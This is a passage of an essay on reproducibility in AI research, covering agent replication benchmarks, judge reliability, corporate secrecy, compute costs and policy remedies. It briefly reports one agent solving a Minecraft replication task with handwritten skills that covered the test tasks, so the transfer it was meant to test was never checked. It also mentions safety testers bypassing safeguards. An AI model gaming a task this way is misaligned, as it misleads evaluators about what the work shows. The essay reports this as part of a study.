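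### How good agents are at replication

These surveys measure the papers and the replicators together. To measure the replicators, researchers have given different agents the same papers.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers from scratch, without the authors' code. The team worked with the papers' authors to divide the replications into 8,316 small requirements. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the available credit. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning earned 41% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 earned 27%. Both models are now far out of date.

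*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the material released with a paper helps in reproducing it. The researchers chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and selected one result from each in advance, from the experiment that needed the fewest resources but would still support the main claim. Four agents then tried to reproduce these results.

| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
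|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Gundersen's group found the same pattern by hand. But even with everything available, the best agent failed on most papers. Agents tended to give up early, and failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing they were allowed. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Results also varied greatly between agents. On the papers without weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result 67% of the time and MiniMax-M2.7 only 27%. The team did not test any of the strongest models, so these rates understate what agents could do in 2026.

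An AI judge graded the runs, and three people then graded all 396 runs that had started, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's F1 score, which falls when it passes bad attempts or fails good ones, was 0.82 out of 1. PaperBench's judge had scored 0.83, but it was grading single requirements rather than whole papers.

UniPat AI tested the strongest models in *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026), which contains 93 tasks, mostly from physics, chemistry and biology. In each task, an agent has to rebuild a key experiment from a paper using the field's specialist software, such as an antenna simulator. The evaluators then delete the agent's results, rerun its program in a clean environment with no internet connection, and score only the new output, so an agent can't pass by copying numbers from the paper. An attempt counts as a full reproduction only if it earns more than 90% of the credit on a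 hidden list of requirements.

The best of ten agents fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks, or 14%, and on 71 tasks no agent succeeded. Average credit ranged from 28% to 59%, so agents often got far without finishing. They were better at setting up and running experiments than at showing that the results supported the claim. Simple checks were automatic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, judged the rest, including its own work. To check the scoring, the developers ran it on good, partial and invalid attempts at each task, and two other experts reviewed every task.

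### Training an agent to replicate

Agents can also learn to replicate. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, built a set of 310 tasks called Replica from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, the agent sees a paper with one chart blanked out. It has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to produce the chart from an experiment of its own, usually a much smaller one than the original. An AI judge scores five things:

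- how closely the chart matches the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing
- whether it was honest

The team used the judge's scores to train Faraday, a model with 27 billion weights that hands the programming to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the tasks it had trained on and 60% of new tasks. On the new tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

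The transcripts show why matching a paper's chart is not enough to reproduce its result. One paper describes an agent that learns skills by exploring the game Minecraft and uses them on new tasks. Faraday ran the learning phase, but Claude's best attempt used handwritten skills, including ones that solved the test tasks, so it never tested whether learned skills transferred.

Faraday was trained to score well with the same judge that graded it, so the comparison is only as reliable as the judge. To check the judge, the team asked 20 people who had or were studying for doctorates to rank attempts at the same task. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.19 between the judge and people, and 0.30 between people. This means the judge and a person put about 60% of pairs in the same order, and even two experts agreed on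 only about 65%. The team had picked tasks on which the judge disagreed most with a simpler one, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks.

In a second study, people preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' attempts in 29 of 41 cases. The team had chosen cases in which the judge had already found a large advantage for Faraday, and Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore doesn't establish whether people prefer Faraday's attempts in general.

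### What a low success rate means

If false claims never pass the test, SAI's 8% success rate is the share of papers that are sound multiplied by the chance that a replicator succeeds with a sound one. The rate would be 8% if 80% of papers were sound and replicators succeeded with 10% of those, or if 20% were sound and they succeeded with 40% of those. The rate alone can't show which is closer to the truth, so it doesn't establish that 92% of the best AI papers are wrong.

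PaperBenchX gives some idea of how often replications fail because of the replicator rather than the paper. Its developers admitted a task only after an expert had built a working version of the experiment and run it from start to finish, so every experiment could be done with the materials provided. The best agent still failed on 86% of them. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and an agent that confirms only 14% of true claims fails to confirm it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true falls only to about 67%, even if the agent never confirms a false one. SAI used a different system on different papers, so its chance of confirming a true claim may have been much higher or lower. Nobody can work out how many of its failures point to false claims without knowing that chance.

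Evidence that a claim is false is more useful than a failure to confirm it, so the challenge's 23% is more interesting than SAI's 92%. But the 23% includes claims on which teams disagreed. The commenter found that other participants' agents had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations' agents had refuted. Someone has to check each of those 142 claims to see who was right, as with the endpoint at 2/3.

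A high success rate can make papers seem more reliable than they are, because a result can be repeatable and still not support the conclusion. If researchers compare a new method with a badly tuned old one, a rerun will reproduce the unfair comparison. Gundersen and colleagues mention a study of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, which found less progress than papers in that field had reported.

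### What cheap agents cannot supply

Raff took six years to try to reproduce 255 papers, while volunteers in the ICML challenge covered almost nine times as many in 19 days. For papers with modest experiments, the work of a first attempt is no longer the main obstacle to replication.

SAI estimated what it would cost to rerun each paper completely at Google Cloud's public rates. According to 机器之心, the median was about $8,900, 17 papers would cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. Hugging Face gave $20 of GPU credit, about 0.2% of the median cost, to each of the first 750 participants who asked. This may help explain why some participants tested claims on only a handful of examples. More computing would not always help, though. On the most expensive papers in RECLAIM, the agents used 6% of their allowance and succeeded once in 48 attempts.

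In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, its instructions for the agents, Hugging Face told them to attempt an independent reproduction even when no code, data or trained model was available. The agents couldn't recover a dataset that the authors never shared, so they had to guess.

Thousands of attempts by agents are also less independent than they look. Many participants used the same few language models, which may misread a paper in the same way, and a single model graded all the results. If a paper's code was published before a model was trained, the model may have learned from it, making its apparent reimplementation partly a copy. Salunkhe and colleagues consider this less likely for papers whose authors never released any code.

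Agents also create work for people. Abid concludes that humans still have to spot flawed assumptions, interpret behavior that appears only in long experiments, and judge results that aren't numbers. For PaperBenchX, experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours preparing 93 tasks, about ten hours each, largely to define what would count as success. Falck's team paid its human judges £150 per task. A conference that wanted reliable verdicts on 6,000 papers would need much of this labor, even if the attempts were free.

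### A conference track for refutations

Someone who finds a serious error in a published AI paper has few good places to report it. In June 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proposed in *Position* that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They argue that reviewers will inevitably let some flawed papers through and that conferences have no robust way to correct the record afterwards. An official track would give researchers credit for work that now brings them little.

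One of their examples was a paper on min-p, a method for choosing each token a language model writes. ICLR, another major conference, had selected the paper for a talk in 2025, when it was the 18th highest-scoring submission. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, recalls that a labmate spent three months trying to improve on min-p, then discovered that almost any such method could be made to look best if the comparison did not control for how much each method had been tuned. Finding this took someone who knew the subject and was willing to spend months on another team's result.

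Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal covers the track's design, principles for reviewing its papers, and potential pitfalls. The ICML challenge has since shown that refutations can also be wrong and that an agent can now produce hundreds of them, which is a serious danger for any such track. Before accepting a refutation, reviewers would need to see the full evidence and hear from the original authors, without giving those authors the final say. A track that accepts only refutations would also give researchers another reason to report failures rather than confirmations.

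NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running program for replication studies, would become an official track at the conference. The track accepts replications whether they confirm the original claim, support part of it or fail. Authors must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, where review is open and continuous and authors can revise in response to experts. This is slower than posting a logbook, but someone other than the replicator has to check the result before it appears under the conference's name.

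## Withheld code, weights, data and computing power

Many failures in the ICML surveys came from a missing file that the authors could easily have supplied. Companies that build leading models withhold far more, usually on purpose.

Outsiders need the original code to rerun an experiment, the weights to test the system on their own machines, and the training data to rebuild it faithfully. Without enough computing power, they can rebuild only a small version, which is poor evidence about an ability that may appear only in large ones.

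### What companies disclose

Every year a group of university researchers uses 100 yes-or-no questions to grade AI companies on what they make public about their main model. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 companies. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

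Part of the fall comes from the grading. The researchers rewrote the questions for 2025 and added companies they had not graded before. Six of the 13 companies sent no report, so the researchers had to search for the answers themselves. But Meta and OpenAI sent reports and still lost 29 and 14 points. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025, even though its total score of 66 was the third highest.

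For replication, a few of the 100 questions matter much more than the average:

| What outsiders need | What they need it for | Companies that provide it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Rerunning the training | 1 |
| Weights | Testing the system independently | 5 |
| Code and prompts for the ability tests | Rerunning the reported tests | 2 |
| Enough detail to recreate the training data | A faithful rebuild | At most 2 |
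| Compute used in the final training run | Planning a full-scale rebuild | 2 |

Twelve of the companies published test scores for their models. None reported how far the training data overlapped with the test problems, so readers can't rule out contamination.

Companies that publish weights often withhold the rest. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the best-known developers of open-weight models in 2025, all ranked in the bottom half of the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none described its training data as the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

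Papers are also becoming harder to get. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, citing seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but one researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today. DeepMind responded that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Joshua Berkowitz's blog.

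A six-month wait only delays replication, but open-weight models trail closed ones by just about four months. By the time the paper appears, other laboratories may have matched the result by another method, as DeepSeek did with o1, and few people will still want to test the original one. If the company never approves the paper, outsiders have no method to test.

### The cost of a full-scale rebuild

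Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Epoch AI multiplied about 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of around $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on hardware and electricity prices, gave the same total. This is a weak check because both calculations use the same number of chip hours, which Epoch AI had to infer from vague public statements by xAI.

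No university could pay to repeat Grok 4's training. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. Training Grok 4 on four H100s, a better setup than most of them had, would take about 7,000 years. The survey is small and dates from April 2024, but published work is consistent with it. The accepted papers examined in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) used a median of four GPUs.

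Even rich computing departments spend far less than replication would require. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a survey of American computing departments that grant doctorates. A department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million a year on all its research, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Grok 4.

The gap in computing power is also widening. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold each year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys only about 1.5 times as much performance as the year before. If both trends continue, the share of a leading model's compute that a laboratory can buy on a fixed budget will shrink by about 70% a year. Old results get cheaper to rebuild, but slowly. The same calculation would cost about a seventh as much after five years.

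Costs in dollars are less certain. Epoch AI says they are rising 3.5-fold a year. But Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose only tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly doubled each year. The database may lack estimates for the most expensive recent runs, since companies seldom disclose what they spend.

The final training run is only part of what a company spends to develop a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Their estimates are 12% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% for its rival MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A rebuilder can skip most of that work with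 a complete description but has to repeat some of it when details are withheld, which makes the rebuild more expensive and less likely to succeed.

Academics have the resources to retrain small models. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that four newer GPUs could repeat the training in 18 days with the same hyperparameters. The version with 6.9 billion weights would take the same four GPUs 170 days. The team estimated both retraining times by timing a few training steps on random data and multiplying, and did not test whether retraining would produce the same model.

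Scarce compute also delays the experiments that show why a method works. OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 system that matches pictures with text, did much better than earlier systems, and researchers at first credited its training objective. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that controlled experiments later showed the objective mattered less than researchers had claimed. They think such corrections would come sooner if more small groups could afford to train models.

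### Google's breast-cancer screening system

In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported in Nature that their AI system read mammograms more accurately than the doctors who first read them. They tested it on scans from 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States. In the British test, the system's rate of false alarms was 1.2 percentage points lower than the doctors', and its rate of missed cancers was 2.7 points lower. In the American test, the reductions were 5.7 and 9.4 points.

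The team released neither the weights nor its training code. It said the code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. It pointed to open-source versions of the main components and said the paper described the rest well enough for others to replicate it.

Benjamin Haibe-Kains of the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto and his co-authors disagreed. In a comment that Nature printed that October, they wrote that the study's lack of detailed methods and code "undermines its scientific value." The paper omitted several hyperparameters for the system's three neural networks. It also omitted the settings for the random changes that the program made to scans during training, which can strongly affect how well a network learns. Haibe-Kains's group objected that nobody outside Google could check the results, but did not claim that the results were wrong.

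McKinney's team replied that it had to protect patients' privacy and repeated that its code was tied to internal systems. It had used the American scans under a license and could not share them, though researchers can apply for access to the British archive. The team also published an addendum with more technical details.

Privacy is a strong reason to withhold the scans. Patients did not agree to have them published, and removing names doesn't always make medical data anonymous. Privacy can also justify withholding weights, because a network sometimes memorizes training examples. But training settings such as the learning rate reveal nothing about patients, so the team could have published them from the start. The code's dependence on internal systems is a weaker reason for withholding it. Outsiders could not have run the code, but they could have read it to find the missing settings.

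An outside test would have avoided most of these problems. Google could have sent the finished program to a hospital, under a contract that forbade copying it, and the hospital could have run it on its own scans without sending any patient's data to Google. That would not have tested the training method, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a program mainly needs to know whether it works on new patients. The question also became commercially important in November 2022, when Google licensed its mammography technology to iCAD, a company that sells cancer-screening software.

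### Reasons for secrecy

Critics sometimes underrate companies' reasons for secrecy, the most serious of which is the risk of misuse. A company can't withdraw downloaded weights as it can a paid service, and anyone who has them can train the safeguards away. The AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards shows what a model could do once they are removed. Secrecy also gives more protection than it used to. Two students rebuilt GPT-2 while OpenAI was still releasing it in stages, but nobody can rebuild a leading model of 2026 on a student's budget.

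But a company that warns about its own model gains from the warning, which advertises the model's power and gives the company influence over legislation. People should therefore be able to check the warning. Vetted testers can do that without the weights becoming public, as the institute did. The danger of misuse also doesn't explain why companies publish so little about less sensitive tests. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies had tested their model's risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published a risk test that outsiders could repeat.

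The commercial argument for withholding is that companies will not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model if competitors can copy it immediately. Denain and Wu's figures support this argument, because a competitor that learns what worked can skip much of the experimentation. Anthropic accuses MiniMax, the company with the highest share of spending on final runs, of copying from its model Claude. The evidence is thin, though, since Z.ai also trails the leaders but spends about the same share on final runs as OpenAI. A less respectable motive is fear of copyright lawsuits, which Wan and colleagues note discourage companies from disclosing their training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit.

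Customers who buy a model for its advertised abilities still need to know whether it has them. Drug companies, which face the same problem, show regulators trial data that they don't show competitors. Disclosure doesn't always hurt business either. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the top three companies in the index, all sell mainly to other businesses, which have reason to ask what they are buying. IBM even published a breakdown of the $10 million cost of its Granite 3 8B model, including $2 million for the final training run. But IBM had less to lose than OpenAI because its models are much smaller.

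The last argument is that outsiders don't need the program if they have the ideas. The AlphaZero developer Matthew Lai made this argument on TalkChess on December 7, 2018, after another programmer said it would be better to release AlphaZero's code and networks for anyone to test. Lai, who stressed that this was his personal opinion, replied that a release would be a lot of work because AlphaZero was so closely tied to Google's systems, and that it would have little scientific value. He wrote that what mattered was "our ideas and algorithms," which DeepMind had already published.

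For the method claim, Leela Chess Zero showed that Lai was largely right, though its developers also needed settings that are part of the implementation. The next question to Lai in the thread was about one of those settings.

His argument doesn't work for DeepMind's match scores. One forum member wanted to see AlphaZero's games against Brainfish, a version of Stockfish with an opening book. Lai replied that DeepMind had released only the games from the main match and from the tournament openings, so anyone who doubted the Brainfish result had neither the games nor the program.

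### Obstacles for paying users

People who pay for access to a model can test it only until the company changes it. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked, so the scores may exaggerate how much ability it lost. Someone who repeated a March experiment in June would still have failed to get the published result, and might have blamed the original researchers.

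Dated versions solve this problem if the company keeps them available and says which one is in use. In the 2025 index, at least six of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no published policy on versions.

Eventually the company retires the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, an early code-writing model whose name it later reused for other products. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton counted about 100 papers that had used the model. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept it available to them through a special program. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This promise makes later tests possible but doesn't give outsiders the right to run them.

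OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contractually forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. This rules out distillation but does little to hinder replication, because a distilled copy is weak evidence about how the original was trained.

The measures that enforce the ban on distillation do more harm. When OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, it also kept honest testers from seeing how the model reached its answers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, blocks some requests that look like distillation and some about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so outsiders can't fully test it in those areas.

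Limits on the number of exchanges would interfere less with replication. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, while running a 30-problem contest 20 times takes 600. A company could stop copying on MiniMax's scale and still allow thousands of ordinary tests.

### American chip rules and Chinese open models

Outsiders who can't get a closed model's weights often study an open model of similar ability instead, and the strongest open models are Chinese. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

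Chinese AI companies may soon find it harder to train new models. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers instead of importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips entirely.

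The American government has security reasons for the rule, but it could leave researchers everywhere with older models to study. It could also remove some of the few competitors able to try to replicate an American company's result at full scale. The size of these effects will depend on how many licenses the government grants and whether American companies release strong open models of their own. Mozilla reports that one major US laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026.

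### What the remedies restore

Public computing programs make medium-sized rebuilds possible. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version. That is about 7% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, so the program can help people repeat an experiment like Pythia or retrain OpenFold but not rebuild a leading language model. The work may also remain concentrated at the most research-intensive universities, whose researchers used about three-quarters of the computing time on the foundation's existing shared computers between 2014 and 2023.

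A Swiss consortium used public computers to train a national language model and released the weights, data and training code, so outsiders with enough compute can carry out every kind of replication on it. Researchers can use the model to test general claims, such as how much a model's score depends on whether the test problems were in its training data, though this doesn't check any private company's claims.

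Research access lets outsiders test a model while its weights stay private. Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 index said they give outside researchers free credits, and Amazon and IBM also disclosed how many people get more specialized access. The AI Security Institute can test models without their safeguards. But companies grant this access voluntarily and can withdraw it, and a tester who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish an unfavorable result. Access would be more useful if the company agreed beforehand to keep the tested version available and to have no say over publication.

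Testers also need protection, because checking a safety claim often means trying to bypass the safeguards, which a company's terms may forbid. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor, in which companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The US Copyright Office considered a legal exemption for such research that year but declined to recommend one, partly because the obstacles came mostly from companies' terms rather than copyright law. Testers therefore still depend largely on company promises. Wan and colleagues' index covers these promises within a group of seven criteria on monitoring after release. IBM met all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. A safe harbor removes a risk for people who already have access to a model but doesn't provide access to a withheld one.

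Audits could do the most to restore the checks that withholding prevents. An auditor bound to secrecy could search the training data for test problems, count how many runs the company tried before it reported one, and read the records of what people did and what the AI did. Rebuilding the system cannot reveal the number of runs or what those records contain. Everyone else would have to trust the auditor, so it matters who chooses and pays for the audit, and at present the company usually does both. The EU has gone furthest toward an alternative. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including the source code, and from August 2026 lets it fine companies that refuse. But the Commission's job is to enforce the Act and investigate serious risks, and it has no duty to check capability claims such as a score of 80% on a mathematics contest.

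Disclosure laws have advanced faster, but they make less of the withheld material available. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the main websites they copied. California has also required training data summaries since January 2026. A separate California law requires the largest developers to publish a report with each new leading model, describing its catastrophic risks and any role outside evaluators played in assessing them. New York has passed a similar safety law, which takes effect in 2027. A list of websites would have spared the students who rebuilt GPT-2 some guesswork, but they still would not have known which pages OpenAI kept.

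None of these laws requires a company to publish what an outsider would need to repeat an advertised test: the exact version of the model, the prompts and scoring code, the number of attempts, the compute allowed for each problem and the model's answers. A company could release all of that for most tests without revealing its weights or training method. With that information, Epoch AI would not have had to guess why its score for o3 was so far below OpenAI's.
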